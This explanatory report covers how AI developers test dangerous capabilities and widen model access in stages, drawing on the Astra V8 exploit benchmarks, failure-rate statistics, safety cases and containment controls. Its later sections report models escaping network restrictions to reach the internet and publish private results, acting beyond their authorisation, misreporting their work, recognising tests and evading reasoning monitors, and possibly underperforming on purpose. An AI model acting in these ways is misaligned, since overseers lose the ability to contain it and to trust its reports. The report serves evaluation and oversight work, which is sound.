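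One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8 into working attacks. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. A flaw gets full marks if any of five attempts takes complete control, so some attempts may have failed.

The perfect score was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI suspected contamination, because the flaws were old enough that Astra could have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. Exploiting published flaws is dangerous wherever people haven't updated their software, but it is a different ability from attacking a system through flaws that nobody knows about. Because the score was perfect, the test also couldn't measure how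 much further Astra's ability extends.

OpenAI then built an internal version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public between June and August 2026. These dates fall after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so memory is a poor explanation for its results. Astra took complete control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing far less text. It also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks. However, the test covered only one piece of software, and its tasks began with flaws that people had already found.

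Sandbox Bench, another internal test, was closer to what the threshold describes because all but one of the flaws it included were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. But these were prepared challenges, so OpenAI still needed to know whether Astra could break into a complete, well-protected product.

In the expert-led work, Astra received the source code of a widely used browser, ordinary research tools and a goal, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. OpenAI's specialists supervised it for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research, because the threshold concerns what a model can do without human help.

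After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. An automatic scorer would probably have recorded a success and stopped there. The specialists asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test on a well-protected operating system, Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control within 12 hours.

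On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The expert-led work was the most direct evidence, while the automated tests showed that the skill extended beyond two products and was far greater than Sol's. The conclusion depends partly on judgement, because the first condition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes complete expert-led attacks on only two. Given the possible harm, it was reasonable to treat the threshold as met despite this doubt.

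The system card, published two days later, includes a result that seems to conflict with this. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and that Astra found previously unknown flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The targets may have differed in difficulty, and Irregular allowed no access to the public internet, while OpenAI's specialists allowed web access. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests show that it can't break into everything under those conditions, but the two successes that OpenAI's specialists checked are still valid.

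### When the results conflict

When automated and manual results conflict, a team should first check whether both tests used the same model version and conditions. The automated test may have used an earlier version, a shorter time limit or stricter safeguards. If so, both results may be correct, and the useful one is from the test that matches the version and access the developer plans to offer.

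If the automated score is low but an expert has found something worrying, the team should try to reproduce the finding. If the team can reproduce it, the finding stands, and the team should work out why the automated test missed it and add a test that would have caught it. One failed attempt doesn't prove the expert wrong, because a model may succeed only once in 20 tries. The team should treat the danger as real until it has repeated the attempt often enough.

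Averaging automated and manual scores can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on an automated hacking test, but a specialist gets it to break into a well-protected server and rates the danger at 90. If the limit for release is 60, the model passes with an average of 55. Adding ten more automated tests with scores of 20 would lower the average to about 26, though the model could still break into the server just as easily. One verified success disproves the claim that a model *can't* do something, however many other tests the model fails.

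Claims about how often a model fails are different because they depend on its successes as well as its failures. A team can pool the rates from two tests only if both sampled the same kind of use. Expert attackers look for failures, so combining their results with those from ordinary conversations gives a rate that doesn't describe either kind of use.

When the automated score is high and the experts are not worried, the team should look for contamination, cheating and faulty tasks, then repeat the test with new tasks, as OpenAI did after ExploitBench. It should also ask what the experts' view is based on. If they tried hard to get dangerous help and failed, that is some evidence of safety, though weaker than the evidence of danger that a success would provide. If they examined the successful answers and found that they wouldn't work, that explains the high score. OpenAI reports a case in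 between, in which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gave one of Astra's answers full marks in a test of evading biosecurity screening, but its experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable. A more realistic test is the sensible next step in such a case.

Automated tests can also conflict with one another. Astra exceeded OpenAI's indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High biological capability, but scored 45% on the fourth, below the threshold of 54%. One of those three results depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%, but would have scored 90% if every refusal counted as a success. OpenAI used the higher figure because a refusal is weak evidence of what the model knows. It also suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative. It still treated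 Astra as High, as a precaution, and said that laboratory trials might later change that conclusion.

A laboratory trial could justify such a change only if it addresses the same question about a similar model. The 2025 trial with novices isn't a reason to discount Astra's high scores, because it tested older models and was too small to rule out a moderate gain.

The team should report each result separately, explain any conflict between results and describe what evidence would settle it. If the conflict remains when the decision is due, the team should report that too, because a single combined score would hide it from the people deciding.

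## Setting the pass mark for wider access

Before widening access to a model, the developer must judge from the test results whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability defined in advance. If it hasn't, the release can go ahead without special protection against that risk. If it has, the developer must also decide whether the safeguards are good enough for the next group of users, since safeguards that are adequate for 200 vetted partners may fail once millions of strangers can sign up.

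### How the thresholds are worded

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI places a model at its "High" level if it can "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". "Counterfactual" here means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or, once connected to the right equipment, make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

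Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar threshold, which a model reached if it would significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, obtain and use such weapons. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the test was whether a model would give people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

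A model could cross one of these thresholds and not another. An uplift trial gives fairly direct evidence on OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds, because both concern what a novice could do with help. Expected harm also depends on how many people would try, which no test of the model can measure.

None of the three definitions contains a number. OpenAI sets indicative numerical thresholds for its automated tests, but these only inform the decision, which rests on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Relying on judgment is sensible because many benchmarks turn out to have broken tasks, but it also allows a developer under pressure to release to find reasons to discount a high score.

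### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's staff compile the automated results into a Capabilities Report. For a model above a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how harm could happen, how well each protection works and how much risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reads both. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower access. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees it, and the board can reverse it.

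The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. Therefore, only the board can overrule the chief executive, and it has to know about a problem in time to act.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made these decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a comparison of company policies, notes that high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Under Google DeepMind's plan, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. The plan listed three councils as examples but did not specify which would make the final decision.

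Stelling and colleagues found the same vagueness in most of the 12 frameworks they examined. They also found that only Anthropic described in detail the role of a senior executive responsible for risk. Without such an executive, the person who assesses the risk may also be responsible for meeting the launch date.

### Matching safeguards to the next group

OpenAI lists the ways in which the proposed release could lead to severe harm, assigns safeguards to each, and sets a level of effectiveness that each safeguard must reach. Against malicious users, it can rely on one or more of three claims:

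| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Users can't get the dangerous help | How often expert and automated attackers succeed for the resources they spend |
| Monitoring stops misuse before it does unacceptable harm | The share of harmful use that monitors catch, and how quickly staff respond |
| The people with access won't misuse it | Identity checks, and attempts by testers to open accounts without detection |

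A developer can rely heavily on the last claim when releasing a model to partners, but not for a general release. It then needs much stronger evidence for the other two claims, even if the model and its filters haven't changed.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a team sends 3,000 harmful requests to the finished product and every one fails to get usable help. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same small probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

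(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out a rate of 0.1% with more than 95% confidence.

How much harm that allows depends on the number of relevant requests, meaning those of the kind the team tested:

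| Relevant requests a day | Failures a day still possible after 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to limit failures to one a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 150,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3,000,000 |

The same test result that supports a small preview may therefore provide very little evidence about the risk of a general release. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.16% (4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials). An imperfect grader also raises the bound. If the grader catches only 85% of failures, the bound after 3,000 trials with no recorded failures is about 0.12% instead of 0.1%.

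Running three million trials is feasible. At the illustrative prices used earlier for the phishing test, generating and grading that many answers would cost about $63,000. Finding three million prompts that really differ from one another is much harder.

The 3,000 trials may come from 60 original ideas with 50 attempts each, as in the phishing test. If the attempts based on one idea always succeed or fail together, the team has effectively run 60 trials, and the upper bound is about 5%, or 50 failures a day at 1,000 daily requests. Usually the attempts are only partly correlated. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per idea and *r* is the correlation between them. With 50 attempts per idea and a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials count as about 508 independent trials, and the bound rises to 0.59%. The team can't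 estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, so it has to use an estimate from an earlier model that did fail.

Attackers are a bigger problem because the calculation assumes that users' requests resemble the test prompts. Someone who finds a working jailbreak will use it again and may publish it. If 100 of a million daily requests use a trick that works half the time, the product fails 50 times a day, however many ordinary prompts it passed in testing. Widening access also lets in more people who might find such a trick. If each skilled attacker has a 1% chance of finding one in a week, a group of ten has about a 10% chance, and a group of a thousand is almost certain to find one. The effort attackers need is therefore often a more useful measure than the share of prompts that succeed. If four experts found nothing in 200 hours, for example, the developer can compare that with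 the time a real attacker might spend.

A clean test result also doesn't show how a model will behave in situations the test left out. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. Running those evaluations more times would probably not have revealed these failures.

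Layered safeguards let a team show a low failure rate with fewer trials. If the model refuses all of 3,000 harmful requests, and a separate filter blocks all of 3,000 harmful answers, each layer's failure rate has an upper bound of 0.1%. If the two fail independently, the combined bound is about one in a million, from 6,000 trials instead of three million. But independence is a strong assumption. A request written in code might get past both the model's refusals and the filter, so the team should also attack the two layers together.

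### Estimating failures too rare to see

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to look beyond the number of prompts tested. A model may answer the same prompt safely a thousand times and then dangerously once. The paper therefore estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will respond to it in the unwanted way, rather than counting the prompt as a pass or a fail. The estimate can come from sampling many answers or from calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful text.

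They then looked at the riskiest prompts in the sample. A larger sample usually contains a riskier worst case, and they found that this worst case grows predictably. For the riskiest prompt, −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of a million about once in three. A team that tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

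Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against samples up to a thousand times larger and found that they could predict the appearance of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. This is good evidence that the curve continues when the prompts come from the same source. It is weaker evidence about a release, where new users may ask different things and some will deliberately search for the worst prompt. The fitted line also depends on a few extreme values, so one unusual prompt can change the forecast a lot.

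Williams and colleagues based their forecasts on simulated conversations, not this kind of extrapolation, and the forecasts went wrong mostly where the simulation differed from the product. Extrapolating from prompts tested in an environment unlike the product would repeat those errors at a larger scale. A developer can test the extrapolation on its own data by fitting the curve to a tenth of its prompts and checking whether it predicts the worst cases in the rest. After release, the developer can repeat the check with real requests.

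A team can also look where failures are most likely. OpenAI's LASER sampling method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. Such methods find failures efficiently, but the team still has to sample the rest of the data. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million recorded conversations as suspicious. The team replays 2,000 of those and finds 20 failures, for an estimate of about 100 in the whole suspicious group. It then replays 3,000 of the other 990,000 and finds none. By the 3/*n* rule, that larger group could still contain up to 990 failures, far more than the suspicious group.

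### Fixing the mark before the results arrive

A team that keeps testing until it gets a batch with no failures will eventually get one, even if the model hasn't improved. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 trials has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. After 14 such batches, the chance that at least one showed no failures is about 50%. A pass mark is only useful if the team writes it down before the first batch and reports every batch it ran.

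The written pass mark should state the model and release scope, the number of trials, the number of failures allowed, and how the team will treat refusals, crashes and repeated runs. It should also name the person who can grant an exception. If the developer fixes a weakness and retests the model, the retest should use new prompts.

The allowed number of failures has to be based on a judgement about how much harm is tolerable, which developers seldom state. Stelling and colleagues assessed how well 12 companies define their tolerance for risk, and all scored below 25%. The companies' thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing each level of danger with a required level of protection, for example "if novices succeed twice as often with the model, attackers must need at least 500 hours to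 defeat the safeguards". The numbers in that example are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own.

OpenAI's treatment of Critical models shows why it matters when a safeguard standard is set. Its 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI described the safeguards such a model required in the same post that announced Astra's Critical rating. The company may have settled on them earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether it chose the standard first or adjusted it to what Astra's protections could achieve.

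The pass mark also needs a safety margin, because a test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the framework, thezvi argued that no team of testers can discover everything a model can do that people across the internet will, so thresholds have to allow for more ability than the tests show. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on that version, contrasts it with Anthropic's policy at the time, which had a "safety buffer" meant to trigger action before a model reached the dangerous level.

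The size of the margin should depend on how much users could raise the model's score before the next test. If better tools and prompts have raised earlier models' scores by about 3 points a month, and the next full test is four months away, a limit of 60% requires a pass mark of 48%, before any allowance for statistical error. The objection to a wide margin is that it will hold back safe models. At some point it is more honest to treat the threshold as crossed and focus on safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra's biological abilities.

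### Safety cases

A safety case tries to explain why a release is safe, which a threshold and a set of test scores don't do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as an argument about deployment in a given context, and notes its long use in safety-critical industries. The context matters for wider access because a case written for vetted partners no longer holds when the developer opens the model to the public.

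Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that AI safety cases typically use: that the model can't do the dangerous thing, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it could, and that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Each depends on different tests. The first argument fails if a better prompt brings out the ability, and the third fails if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

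Suppose a developer wants to give 500 security companies a model that exceeds the developer's cyber threshold. The developer argues that this won't create an unacceptable risk of a serious attack because the companies are trustworthy, monitoring would stop anyone who stole an account, and the model won't attack outside systems on its own. It provides evidence for each reason and asks reviewers to look for gaps. A reviewer might find that closing a stolen account takes two days. Astra needed 41 hours to build a working attack on a fully protected browser, so a thief using a similar model would have time to finish, and the argument about monitoring would fail even if every filter had passed its tests.

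The safety case format doesn't set how safe a system must be. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable. A well-organised case can also persuade people more than its evidence justifies, particularly when its writers want the release to go ahead.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

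OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set a level that blocks further progress. Records of what agents do should go into storage that nobody can later alter. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report, says training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

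IT之家 also reports that several senior managers, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a much stronger check than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, so they don't give anyone a veto over a release.

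The proposal also calls for "pre-mortems", in which people explain in advance how a run could go wrong. These should help with overconfidence, but in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi still worries that a case built by listing risks will miss the ones nobody listed. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He considers the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

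### When a developer changes its own rules

All of this depends on the developer keeping its pass mark when the result is inconvenient. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that leading developers set conditions for halting development or deployment if their protections were inadequate, and allowed for updating their policies as they learned more.

One of the best-known of these conditions was Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective from 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety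 Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make matters worse. Developers with weaker protections would continue and set the pace of development, while the one that paused would lose the chance to study leading models. Anthropic also argued that a single company could not implement some of the strongest safeguards alone.

The argument has some force, since stopping one dangerous model does little good if a rival releases another. However, a pause that requires a significant lead is least likely when several developers are close together, which is also when each has most reason to cut its testing short. Anthropic has still slowed down on occasion, though nobody outside the company could have relied on it to do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports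 that the company delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but the general standard can still fall, a danger that Stelling and colleagues see in any rule based on what competitors do.

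A rule change can strengthen a framework as well as weaken it. For example, the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 adds protections to its existing framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the existing framework dates largely from 2023. Readers can most easily tell whether a change weakens a rule if the developer publishes the old and new wording together, gives its reasons, and states whether its current model would have passed under the old rule. The law offers limited help because, although California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, a developer that changes the framework first may not have broken it.

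Common standards would address Anthropic's argument about competition more directly. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each one. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

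Perplexity is easy to measure, but it is only distantly related to the harms that thresholds are meant to prevent. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures on its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

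## Widening access in stages, holding it and pulling it back

Once a model has met its pass mark, the developer still has to decide how to give the next group access. Releasing in stages lets the developer learn from real use before more people get access, but only if staff know what to look for and can withdraw access.

### Planning a stage

The plan should state who gets access, what the model can do for them, which safeguards apply, what staff will monitor, how long the stage will last, and which findings would lead the developer to advance, hold or reverse it. During a hold, the developer admits no new users and adds no functions, but existing users keep their current access. In a reversal, the developer withdraws some users' access, some functions or the whole model. The table shows a possible plan for the earlier example of a developer offering a model above its cyber threshold to 500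 security companies.

| Part of the plan | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Users | Up to five named people in each company, with no sharing of accounts |
| Functions | Finding flaws and building attacks on software that the company owns or has permission to test |
| Safeguards | Identity checks, a filter on requests aimed at other targets, and an eight-hour limit on unattended work |
| Monitoring | Software checks every session, and staff read every alert plus 200 random sessions a week |
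| Length | At least four weeks and at least 100,000 sessions |
| Advance if | Nobody attacks an outside system, monitors catch at least 95% of planted misuse, and false alarms interrupt fewer than one legitimate session in 200 |
| Hold if | A result misses its mark, logs are incomplete, or staff haven't yet fixed a known jailbreak |
| Reverse if | Staff confirm an attack on an outside system, can't close a stolen account within an hour, or lose the ability to monitor |

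The plan needs a minimum number of sessions because four weeks of light use would provide little evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 sessions without an incident put the upper bound on the incident rate at about one in 33,000 sessions. Applying this bound to the next group assumes that the monitors catch every incident and that the next group will behave like the current one, which is unlikely if the next group is the public.

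Staff also need time to confirm incidents. If that takes five days, a decision on the last day of a four-week stage relies on about 23 days of evidence, because most incidents from the last five days will still be unconfirmed.

Colleagues outside the monitoring team plant misuse by sending forbidden requests through ordinary accounts, then count how many the monitors catch. Catching 57 of 60 meets the 95% threshold, but the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 86% to 99%. A developer that wants to be confident of the true rate has to plant several hundred requests.

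Widening access, holding it and pulling it back require different amounts of evidence. Widening should require a good result on every measure, while a serious unresolved doubt is enough for a hold. In an emergency, whoever is on duty should be able to stop the model alone, but restarting it should require a review. The developer should keep the previous version running until the stage ends, because managers will hesitate to withdraw the new model if customers have nothing to go back to.

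### OpenAI's research, internal and external stages

In its November 2026 account of how it manages risk, OpenAI divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and reviews the safety of the model and its safeguards before each advance. OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage.

During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model's alignment, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It has concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it cuts off the whole cluster. It also restricts what the model may do inside its sandbox and runs the work in virtual machines (simulated computers that separate it from the real ones). Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out or contact agents they should be isolated from.

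In the internal stage, employees use the model for practical work. IT之家 reports that they can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure. Relatively few people use the model at this stage, but it has unusually deep access, which makes the stage more dangerous than general release for some risks. OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring during this stage, and watches especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send data to unauthorised places.

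GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it at all. OpenAI says it then kept Astra restricted for a period before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Monitors covered all use with tools and could page a person who had the power to stop the work. OpenAI then based its monitoring of outside users on this system.

It is less clear who has to approve each advance. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board, so outsiders can't tell which decisions either body sees. But the committee has twice formally requested a delay of models, according to court testimony from its chair, Zico Kolter, quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site concerned with the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

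A hold or reversal also has to take effect quickly. In August, OpenAI said its monitoring was designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 20 September, a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

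OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room. IT之家 reports that it can cut off a research workload's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects don't each have to build their own off switch. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide to stop a workload, so another incident could still run for hours unless they also decide faster.

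Before any of this, OpenAI had pulled back its internal deployment of the long-running model whose failures its evaluations had not captured. It disclosed this in July. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the model had been told to keep its benchmark results private, but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

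thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises OpenAI for taking the model offline while it built new safeguards. He warns, however, that using each incident only to patch the latest fault leaves the underlying tendency in place. His objection suggests a stricter condition for letting a model back in. Blocking GitHub and replaying the same task would prove very little. The developer should test whether the model still ignores instructions about privacy when the information is different and there are other ways to publish it.

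### GPT-6 Astra from launch to wider use

Before launch, OpenAI tested how well Astra resisted jailbreaks meant to obtain forbidden help with hacking. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Part of that difference probably comes from how OpenAI built the test. According to the system card, attacking models wrote the fixed jailbreak prompts with instructions to beat earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. To guard against the possibility that Astra had simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacking model that had played no part in producing Astra's training data.

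The refusal rate also measures only one layer of protection, since the released product has classifiers and monitoring behind the refusals. It doesn't account for attackers who keep trying, either. OpenAI's other jailbreak test is more useful for deciding whether to widen access, because the attacker adapts over several turns and Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed.

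OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it later through Daybreak Blue, a tier for defensive use. Accounts that seemed riskier got a version that refused more kinds of requests.

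OpenAI was therefore planning several release scopes for the same model, and each needed its own evidence. A low rate of successful jailbreaks supports releasing the ordinary version, but it offers little reassurance about the testers, who are allowed to do much of what the safeguards would otherwise block. OpenAI has to depend on vetting and monitoring them.

The scope of the release then grew without a new model. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more time to make mistakes and may have fewer people watching when it makes them. A developer should treat such a product as a new stage even if most of its users already have access to the model.

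### Holding back GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also cited how it reported its work to users.

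In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. Mint links these faults to OpenAI's success in reducing "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI faced a choice between a more persistent model and one that reliably stopped at its limits. A change that improves persistence may make stopping less reliable, and vice versa, so a team should measure both on the same tasks.

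OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra but still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further with reinforcement learning and use it in later versions. GPT-6.1 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months after the hold, according to Bloomberg (2026).

According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that involved work as an agent. This suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the problem with scope. But the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported their work, which is close to the second fault that had held back GPT-6.1.

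OpenAI does not appear to have improved the model's restraint by making it give up more easily. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. But the reports of the September decision include no scores for GPT-6.1, so readers can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on the version that failed.

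Some of the other evidence had become weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which makes the same alignment score less reassuring, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI also found that both new models were easier to jailbreak. It adjusted what they would refuse, which thezvi describes as a partial fix. A model's test results cannot be assumed to apply to its successor.

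The biological results were also hard to reconcile. Scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High level fell slightly. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed. That could explain the pattern, but the tests may also measure different skills. A new test using a version of the model trained to try its hardest would help separate the two explanations.

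OpenAI tightened both the model and the scope of its release. At launch, it planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced authorised work such as building exploits. Paying users and developers received the ordinary version immediately, as CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports. OpenAI also expanded monitoring for unauthorised actions and strengthened containment for internal training and testing.

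GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at its High level for AI self-improvement, a risk against which the usual order of stages gives less protection. OpenAI worries that a model could alter test results, write bad training data or mislead researchers about experiments. Employees can give a model access to OpenAI's training systems and outside customers can't, so the internal gate matters more for this risk than the public one.

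The comparison with GPT-6 Astra has the same weakness as OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2. It shows that the new model is about as safe as one already on the market, not that either is safe enough. Thezvi also argues that similar scores mean safety is getting worse, because he expects real tasks to become more demanding and tests more misleading. He may be right, but his argument depends on how much more people will entrust to the new model, which OpenAI could measure after release.

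### How Anthropic and Google divided access

Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview to selected defenders, then followed it with two products, a safeguarded Fable and a less restricted Mythos. The split lets a developer widen access to one product while keeping the other for a small group, but each product needs a different kind of test. Testers should concentrate on breaking Fable's safeguards and on getting Mythos accounts under false pretences. If the two have similar underlying abilities, anyone who defeats Fable's safeguards gets much of what the vetting for Mythos was meant to protect.

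Anthropic hosts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it can also withdraw them. It withdrew them on 12 June, when a US export order suspended both models until 1 July, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils Sol Model Within ChatGPT 5.6* reports.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but withheld it from the public. The company first gave access to members of its Fairwind Program, which Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* describes as governments and trusted partners. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reports that Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams, and forbids partners to resell or share that access. Controls on sharing matter because vetting an organisation achieves little if its staff can pass the account to an unvetted contractor.

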